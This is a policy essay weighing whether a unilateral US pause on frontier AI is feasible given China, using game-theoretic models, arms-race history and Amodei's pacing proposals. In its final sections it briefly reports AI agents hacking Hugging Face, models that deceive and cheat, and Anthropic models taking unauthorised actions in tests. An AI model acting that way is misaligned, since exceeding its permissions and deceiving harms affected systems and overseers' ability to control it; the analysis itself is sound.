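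China's ban on bitcoin mining is probably a closer parallel than the action against Alibaba, because mining also runs on specialised chips in large, power-hungry buildings that local governments like to host. When the State Council called for a crackdown in May 2021, China had nearly half of the world's mining capacity. By July its share had fallen to about zero, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By January 2022 it was back to about a fifth, apparently because miners were operating in secret. The crackdown shows that Beijing can stop most of an activity quickly but has trouble stopping the rest. A ban on frontier training should be harder to evade, because AI developers can't spread out across many small sites as easily as bitcoin miners can.

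Local governments would make limits on AI development harder to enforce, because they compete for AI companies and data centres. A province that had lent money for a large computing centre would have a strong incentive to describe its work as ordinary commercial computing. Officials would probably comply once Xi had made clear that he was serious, as they did with the restrictions on private tutoring, but an ambiguous order to balance safety and development would leave them plenty of room to favour development.

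Open-weight models limit what any government order could achieve. Beijing could stop DeepSeek from training a successor, but people in China and abroad could keep improving the models they had already downloaded, and TC260 acknowledges that a developer can't repair every copy. This limit matters more for withdrawing a dangerous model than for a pause, because training a much more capable model still takes a great many chips.

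The Chinese government has not decided how far to restrict open weights. Xi encouraged openness in July without conditions, while the planning agency has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and the standards body has started drafting rules on how companies release open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China also introduced new export controls on AI in October, though Concordia AI doesn't think they will end open-weight releases. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, which gives China influence that it would not want to lose through a ban.

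Beijing's willingness to order a slowdown is much more doubtful than its ability to do so. The campaign of 2020 and 2021 hit companies that the Party thought had grown too powerful, and it cost investors more than a trillion dollars. But in February 2025 Xi invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang to a meeting meant to encourage private business. The foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as "fearmongering".

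Kendra Schaefer, speaking on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks only a major security incident could change the Chinese government's mind about open-weight releases. She expects the government would then act as it did with COVID-19, clamping down quickly and not sharing what had happened. Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.3 is a small example of this. The company used to list on its website the software flaws the model had found, but it took the list down and now says it will publish new findings through state databases.

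## Whether a pause becomes easier if China is not racing

Supporters of an American pause sometimes answer Bessent and Sacks by denying that there is a race to lose. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article in The Wire China gives them the factual claim they need, and the rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. China is not now racing to build the most advanced AI.
2. China would not start racing if the United States stopped.
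3. So an American stop would not hand China the lead.

Nearly all the evidence about Chinese plans, spending and regulation concerns only the first premise. It shows how China behaves while American companies are ahead and moving fast. Beijing's reluctance to admit Nvidia's chips suggests that it is in no great hurry now, but that might change if the United States paused.

The second premise is a prediction about a situation that has never occurred. The nearest evidence is how Beijing reacted to earlier American moves, such as ChatGPT, the chip controls and Claude Mythos. Those were all advances or restrictions, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to American restraint. When employees of American AI companies asked for help with pacing AI development in July, Hajdari (2026) asked whether China would follow or pull ahead, in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow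 suit*, and there is still no good answer.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a country that isn't racing can still overtake one that has stopped. Chinese companies want better models for ordinary commercial reasons, and they would go on training them during an American pause. The argument also has to assume that China, moving at its ordinary speed, would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. Whether it would depends much more on chips and how long the pause lasts than on what Xi wants.

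### A rule for deciding

The American government doesn't have to be certain about China before it pauses. Let C be the value of pausing while China stays slow, L the value of pausing while China goes ahead, and R the value of not pausing. Let p be the chance that China goes ahead, given an American pause. Pausing is then worth (1 − p)C + pL on average, which is more than R when:

p < (C − R) ÷ (C − L)

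This assumes that C is greater than R and R is greater than L. If C = 3, R = 1 and L = 0, the threshold is two thirds, so the United States should pause unless it thinks China is more likely than that to go ahead. These values are only an illustration, and others give very different thresholds.

| Assumption | C | R | L | Pause if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
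| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 83% |
| Racing is fairly safe | 3 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Chinese leadership is worse | 3 | 1 | −3 | 33% |
| Chinese leadership is a disaster | 3 | 1 | −17 | 10% |
| Any advanced AI may escape control | 3 | 0 | −1 | 75% |

In the last row, both R and L are lower, because an AI that escapes human control is dangerous whoever built it. People who fear this usually have reason to pause at a higher p than they otherwise would, but the increase is smaller than if only American models posed the danger. If racing is so dangerous that R falls below L, pausing is better even if China is certain to go ahead.

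Much of the disagreement about pausing is about these values. *China won't win the AI race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contrasts people who expect AI to bring gradual economic and military advantages with people who expect it to be very hard to control. The first group tends to see reasons to race, while the second thinks the winner's AI would kill everyone. The two groups could agree on every fact about China and still disagree about a pause.

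The chance p is also easy to confuse with the chance that China is racing. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 30% chance of starting to race during a long American pause. If it would overtake the United States 80% of the time when racing and 40% of the time otherwise, p is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. If China were certain never to race, p would still be 40%. For a short pause, the chances of overtaking might be 20% when racing and 5% otherwise, and p would be less than 10%. In this example, shortening the pause reduces p far more than ruling out a Chinese race does.

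A pause is also less risky if the United States can end it quickly, because American companies could restart before China built a large lead. In the starting example, raising L from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 67% to 80%. The lower risk is a reason to prefer a pause with review dates to a permanent ban.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The rule treats China's behaviour as a fixed probability, but Chinese leaders would be making a similar calculation about the United States. People who think a race is inevitable usually compare it to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In that game each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

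In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

The table below gives one country's payoffs in an example of each game. The first column follows a description of the nuclear arms race in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026. A country loses 1 by building bombs, and takes 2 from its rival if it alone builds them. The second column comes from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

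| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 10 |
| It builds and its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both build | −1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival builds | −2 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers within a column matters. If the rival builds, building is the better choice in both games. If the rival holds back, building is better in the prisoner's dilemma (1 against 0) but worse in the assurance game (2 against 10). A promise to pause is therefore worth little in a prisoner's dilemma without some way to punish cheating. In an assurance game, each side has reason to keep its promise as long as it is confident that the other is doing the same.

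The LessWrong post works out which game describes AI. Suppose that a country that builds superintelligence alone gains W if it goes well and loses D if it ends in disaster, and that nothing changes if nobody builds it. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should then also hold back if the chance of disaster is above W ÷ (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

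This formula describes a case in which China holds back, so it doesn't include how bad losing to China would be. Fear of China therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does lower L, so Washington needs more confidence in China before it pauses.

One reader of the post objected that politicians don't weigh the fate of humanity this way. An ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever, which would make W enormous.

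Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result at RAND by a different route. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by neglecting safety. Getting there first is worth A and getting there second is worth B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost k for the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

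(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side equals 2, so both countries race unless the harm from the shared danger exceeds 2. If neglecting safety gains little speed because everyone is waiting for chips, x might be 0.4 and the left side only 0.8. A chip shortage can therefore make cooperation easier. In a version with many rounds, cooperation is also easier while AGI seems far away, provided that steady development yields more in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that a single round between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, but that adding the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation.

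The cautious choice in Abraham and colleagues' model is steady development, which is much less demanding than a halt to training, so their result supports pacing more directly than it supports a pause.

### Closeness, information and safety

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

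A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losing teams get 1 − e from a rival's safe success, where e is enmity. At e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking fewer safety precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ ÷ (en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. The surprising result concerns information. With μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

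| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e, but the pattern makes sense. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When every team knows every team's capability, even a strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by e, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) takes only 30% of full precautions.

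A real company that believes the gap has closed could react the same way, even if the belief is false. When Kimi K3 seemed to erase the American lead in July, this model would have predicted pressure on American developers to test less. An assurance game, by contrast, seems to need more information. The two results are compatible because the model concerns information about a rival's capabilities, while the assurance game concerns whether the rival is keeping a promise to pause. An inspector who could check whether a rival is keeping its promise without revealing its capabilities would help most. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust.

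Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, are more hopeful about a close contest. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should probably run, but two runners who start together should call the race off if they can.

They also consider contests with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI speeds up the growth that pays for the next improvement. Investment then helps a country most when it is already far ahead. Two countries that are nearly level gain little from extra effort, especially since each can match the other's.

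Goldstein and Salib compare racing with jointly agreeing to stop, while Armstrong and colleagues describe what happens when nobody can stop the race. Both can be right, because near-parity makes an agreement more valuable and cheating on it more tempting. DeepSeek's progress might be a good reason for the United States to negotiate with China, but it isn't a reason to stop alone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) provides formulas for both effects. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it compares the harm of losing control with the benefit of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins, the formulas imply that two evenly matched countries will both race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both race or both pause,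 depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one country would win 88% of the time when both moved at the same speed, both pause once the cost exceeds about 3.6, so a clear lead makes a joint pause easier when both governments are very worried. Between 1.4 and 3.6, however, the leader pauses and the other country races. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion", and it is the one American officials fear.

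Two of the model's assumptions make a pause look safer than it might be. The first is that both countries fear losing control equally, although the laggard might well be less worried. The second is that a country that "pauses" keeps some chance of winning, which makes it more like a careful developer than one that has halted training, and a real halt would make racing more tempting for the laggard.

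### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they grant the two assumptions behind such a project: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

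The most immediate danger is war. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. The United States could avoid provoking an attack if it could keep a huge project secret, or if China didn't understand the stakes. China might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and an American victory far from certain.

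Even if nobody started a war, the winner might lose control of its AI. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for any other country to keep up, which would also leave researchers the least time to test their safeguards. Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders would give the few people controlling it as much power over Americans as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so winning the race might destroy American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

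Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is an assurance game, but they also give an example of how a rational government could still end up racing. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. The decision rule gives the same answer. Counting survival as 1 and either disaster as 0 gives C = 1, R = 0.9 and L = 0, so the threshold is 10%. If Washington became convinced that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, it would reverse its choice.

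The argument works best against Americans who believe that superintelligence will decide everything. It applies less to China, whose leaders show little sign of believing this. A government that doesn't expect American superintelligence to threaten its survival has no reason to attack data centres, but also no strong reason to sign a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, both the case for racing and the Manhattan Trap become weaker, though they still expect racing to bring more danger than benefit.

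### Belief in a race can start one

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They describe a security dilemma, in which one country invests in AI to protect itself, its rival sees the investment as a threat and invests too, and each then has more evidence that the other is dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China is not evidently racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

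Paul Triolo made a similar case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He thinks the main danger may be that Beijing or Washington comes to believe the other is ahead, because neither would let the other reach AGI first without responding. TSMC makes the most advanced American chips in Taiwan, so if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

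This is probably the best argument for the second premise. If China speeds up because it feels threatened, an American pause should make it less likely to race, and p would be lower than it looks from Washington. The chip controls are a good example of China speeding up in response to a perceived threat. American officials considered them defensive, but Beijing responded with a huge programme of self-reliance.

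But a security dilemma explains only part of China's effort. Chinese AI companies hurry mainly to beat one another, and an American pause would not change that. A pause also might not look friendly, because some Chinese commentators already suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to keep China behind. To reassure them, the United States would probably have to make a visible sacrifice, such as letting outsiders check that training had stopped.

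### How China might change course

A common objection to relying on China's intentions is that they can change much faster than its capabilities. Xi could order a national AGI programme this month, while a new chip factory takes years to build. The shortage of chips would only partly hold the programme back, because the government could pool the chips that Chinese companies already have. Taking them from Alibaba and ByteDance would be hard to hide, though, and American companies could resume training if they noticed in time.

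A pause might change China's intentions. While American companies are far ahead and still advancing, a Chinese attempt to take the lead would cost a great deal and probably fail. If the American companies stopped, the same attempt would cost less and be more likely to succeed. This is the temptation behind Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion", and it could affect investors and company founders as well as the Politburo.

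The objection also creates a problem for people who want a large American lead. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. A pause would do that. But if every pause provokes a Chinese rush, the United States can never use its lead this way, and the lead does nothing for safety. Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan because they think he assumed that China wouldn't start a war to prevent an American monopoly and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

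A follower can also overtake a leader that doesn't pause. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to take the lead in generative AI. Arbel and Tokson conclude that ideas in AI leak so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They admit that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Those technologies depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy, and so do the chips that AI needs.

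Arbel and Tokson doubt that recursive self-improvement would make a change of leader permanent. They expect diminishing returns because hardware and electricity are limited, and they think competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. If they are right, a lead China gained during an American pause would not last, and L is less bad than American officials assume. People who expect runaway self-improvement should set L much lower, but they usually also think the danger of losing control is greater.

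### Three grounds for thinking a pause feasible

One reason to think the United States could safely pause is that China isn't racing. The other two are that China lacks the means to take the lead, and that it also fears what advanced AI might do. People often treat these reasons as the same, but each needs different evidence and supports a different kind of pause.

China's lack of intention to race is the weakest reason to think a pause would be easier. That intention can change without warning, and its absence doesn't stop Chinese companies from improving their models at their usual speed. It would support a short, reversible American pause, during which Washington could watch for signs that China's intentions had changed.

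If China lacks the means to win, a pause could be safe however much its government wants to. The evidence about China's means is better than the evidence about its intentions, because analysts can count chips and factories more reliably than they can judge what Xi wants. *America First*, a 2026 Substack post, adds that if Chinese companies depend on American models for their progress, they may be racing to keep up without being able to lead. China's lack of means supports a unilateral pause, but only while it lasts. Relying on it also makes it harder to reassure Beijing, because the export controls that prolong it are what Chinese officials resent most.

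Shared fear of losing control of AI could support a long pause by both countries, even if China had plenty of chips and strongly wanted to be first. If that fear outweighed the attraction of winning, the race would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which each country prefers to pause as long as the other does. Each government would also have to believe that the other felt the same fear. Some Chinese officials and Party editors now write about this risk, but none of them has proposed slowing down.

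More fear could also weaken the first ground. An official who becomes convinced that superintelligence could escape human control also believes that it is possible and extremely powerful. The official might then want a treaty, but might equally want China to build it first. Similar reasoning led many Americans who worry about AI to work at the companies building it.

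## Past cases of misjudged rivals and of one side stopping

No country has paused AI development to see how a rival would respond, so people who argue about China look to past arms races. In two of the best-known cases, Americans greatly overestimated a rival. In a third they underestimated one, and in a fourth the United States gave up a weapon while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

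### The German atomic bomb

German scientists discovered in 1938 that the uranium atom could be split. Many of the physicists who pressed for an Allied bomb were Jewish refugees terrified of what Hitler would do with one. In August 1939 two of them, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, urged President Roosevelt to act.

Fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as he did. The warning also served his interests, because he wanted a faster American programme.

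Germany decided against a crash programme that same month. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) gives three reasons. A bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war. The materials and workers it needed were already scarce. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire. The Germans also misjudged their rival, because they thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed either.

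By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no meaningful progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but wouldn't rule it out while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission captured German documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

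The American project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign once there was no German bomb to deter, and he did not tell his colleagues why because he was threatened with deportation. In August 1945 the United States used its bombs on Japan, which had no serious atomic programme. Belfield thinks the scientists' fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That estimate is a guess, because it depends on what the United States would otherwise have spent on atomic research after the war.

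### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by mid-1961 at the latest. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period, and later estimates fell only slowly.

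| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles |
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140 to 200 |
| 1960, Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10 to 25 |
| Later finding | 4, at one site |

The first forecast was more than a hundred times the number of launchers that analysts eventually found. By 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs, so the gap was in its favour.

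Soviet secrecy and bluff caused much of the error. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts still accepted this as fact in June. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, point out that the biggest exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large Soviet threat. Assumptions also mattered. The CIA's analysts, like Groves, reasoned that a lack of firm evidence didn't prove a lack of missiles, while British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about ICBMs.

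Satellite photographs settled the question. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Over the next year, satellites photographed many suspected missile sites, and most turned out not to be missile sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. Belfield dates the correction to an estimate of June 1961, but the sharp cut in the estimated number of Soviet missiles came in September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

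Belfield notes that even then, the United States didn't slow its own build-up. He thinks the false alarm brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years.

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the supposed gap at the RAND Corporation, concluded from the four missiles that Khrushchev had deliberately passed up his only chance to disarm the United States, and so was not bent on world conquest. According to the September estimate, however, the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so the Soviets were waiting for a better one and probably still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They had 105 to 120 in operation by October 1963, according to a later estimate in the State Department's archive. The small force of 1961 is therefore better evidence of the state of Soviet engineering than of Soviet intentions. Analysts who infer China's intentions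 from its shortage of chips could make the same mistake as Ellsberg.

### The Soviet bomb after Hiroshima

Joseph Stalin knew about the American atomic project during the war and did little to match it. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) describes a wartime effort of about 20 physicists and a small staff. Their director, Igor Kurchatov, had asked for more support but got less than he wanted.

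Stalin changed his mind within weeks. In July 1945, after President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him, he told his advisers to hurry, and the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6 led to a crash programme. On August 20 the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of everything from uranium mines to the bomb. It also told him to organise more spying on foreign atomic work and forbade other agencies to interfere. In January 1946 Stalin said he wanted the project built on "a Russian scale" regardless of cost, according to Kurchatov's notes.

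The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date, according to Houghton, a historian of American atomic intelligence. Spying explains only part of the error. The Nuclear Museum estimates that spying saved the Soviets six months to two years, so without it they would probably still have had a bomb by 1951.

The Soviet atomic bomb project is the best historical case for doubting that China would stay slow. The Soviet Union was far behind, but it began to race almost as soon as it saw what the United States could do with the bomb, and its government could pull people and materials out of the rest of the economy. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, attributes much of the speed to central planning. China could similarly pool its companies' chips.

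But the Soviet rush followed an American success, not an American pause. Beijing's reported push to match Claude Mythos fits the same pattern on a much smaller scale. If a striking demonstration sets off a race, an American pause might prevent one by delaying the demonstration. A pause would help less if something else convinced Chinese leaders, perhaps their own companies' models.

### Biological weapons

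On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said their effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable, which is close to what people now say about superintelligence. He also promised that the decision would not leave the United States "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy", because American intelligence would keep watching. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

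The Soviet Union joined the negotiations for a worldwide ban and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The American and Soviet governments had dropped the on-site inspections that Britain had proposed. At the end of 1971, months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities, some built to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

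American intelligence agencies did not keep Nixon's promise very well. The best evidence came almost 18 years after the expansion began, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials then raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times in 14 months. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

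Belfield includes this case as a mistaken race in the other direction. He thinks the Soviets cheated partly because they assumed that the Americans would. American agencies had encouraged that belief by telling the Soviets, through a double agent, that the United States still had a secret weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review from the Federation of American Scientists, says the deception may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception didn't affect the decision. The Soviet leadership's papers don't mention it, but the ones he had date from 1986 or later, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

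Opponents of a unilateral pause can fairly cite this case, because the United States stopped, the Soviet Union sped up, and for years nobody could prove it. However, there is no evidence that the American decision caused the Soviet Union to speed up. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and by the early 1970s new genetic techniques had given its scientists a separate reason to ask for more money.

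The United States also lost little by stopping its biological weapons program. It still had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet biological weapons threatened Europe and China but couldn't reach the American mainland outside Alaska. If China secretly took the lead in advanced AI, distance wouldn't protect the United States.

### How writers on AI use these cases

Belfield, writing for people who work on AI and its risks, worried that they might come to believe a dangerous rival had more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and would then back a crash programme of their own on the scale of the Manhattan Project. At its peak, that project took 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $84 billion a year when he wrote. He wanted people to check first whether China was racing, by tracking chips, government spending and researchers who suddenly stop publishing, though he didn't claim to know that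 it wasn't.

He also advised scientists to remember how much governments need them and to be willing to leave. He warned about secrecy too. Ellsberg believed in the missile gap because he had read classified estimates, and officials classified the estimate that disproved it above Top Secret. The same caution applies to Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

A reader of the essay named Christian objected that it showed hindsight bias, since the physicists of 1939 couldn't know that Germany would give up, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Belfield agreed that the physicists were arguably right to start. But by the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, and almost nobody stopped. Rotblat, who did, acted on information that was available to the other scientists at Los Alamos. Another reader, Pablo, warned that people who have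 put years into a project tend to continue it after their reason for starting has gone.

A reader named Stefan objected to the choice of cases. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out whether people overestimate or underestimate their rivals more often. He mentions in passing that Americans underestimated the Soviet bomb, but he doesn't use this case in his advice.

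Four cases that writers chose to make a point can't show how often countries misjudge their rivals. Someone arguing that countries exaggerate their rivals' strength could add the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the Soviets built only 93 of the model in question. Belfield suspects that exaggeration is more common than underestimation, because governments are cautious and arms makers profit from alarm. That is plausible, but testing it would require a much fuller list of cases.

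### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ran all these programmes, and Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an announcement. Private companies lead AI development, and they also compete with one another. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, nearly eight times Belfield's threshold for a crash programme, although that spending covers much more than AGI research. Proof that China isn't racing might therefore change US policy but have little effect on OpenAI or Google.

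The United States also lost no customers when it gave up biological weapons, whereas a pause on AI would cost American companies a great deal of money. Commercial demand also makes evidence that China is not racing less reassuring than the evidence found in Strasbourg in 1944, which showed that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The Allies then had no German bomb to fear, but Chinese companies would still have customers to develop AI for even if their government were not racing.

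Chinese AI companies that want customers have to show them their products, so outsiders can see much more of China's progress in AI than they could of Soviet missiles. American intelligence took almost four years to correct its December 1957 forecast of Soviet missiles, while an independent analyst corrected the first impression of Kimi K3 within weeks. A secret state programme would be harder to spot because it wouldn't need to sell anything.

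Good evidence doesn't always change minds. The Air Force still estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers after the other agencies had accepted the satellite evidence. Similarly, some people still believe that China is catching up despite the test results of Chinese models.

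## What would happen to the American lead if the United States slowed alone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down and the United States to stay ahead of China. He published two essays on the subject in the autumn of 2026, and he treats the American lead as the limit on how much the country can slow down by itself.

### Amodei's case for pacing and against a pause

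Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that in six to 12 months a similar swarm, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet.

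Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now learn more from studying them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. China limits how far the second step can go, because if democracies slow by more than their lead, Amodei writes in a passage that Qian quotes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that he is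 asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the lead grows because China slows, and Amodei's main tools for slowing it are chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He asks Congress for a law with five parts, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12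 months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than that, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier much further rather than just reach it. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that applied to everyone. Amodei's other two reasons would still count against such a pause, so evidence about China alone might not change his mind.

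### What American companies have already delayed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their own work since July.

| When (2026) | Company | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
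| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, until January at the earliest |

Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first delay followed unauthorised actions by its models during tests. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and temporarily stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

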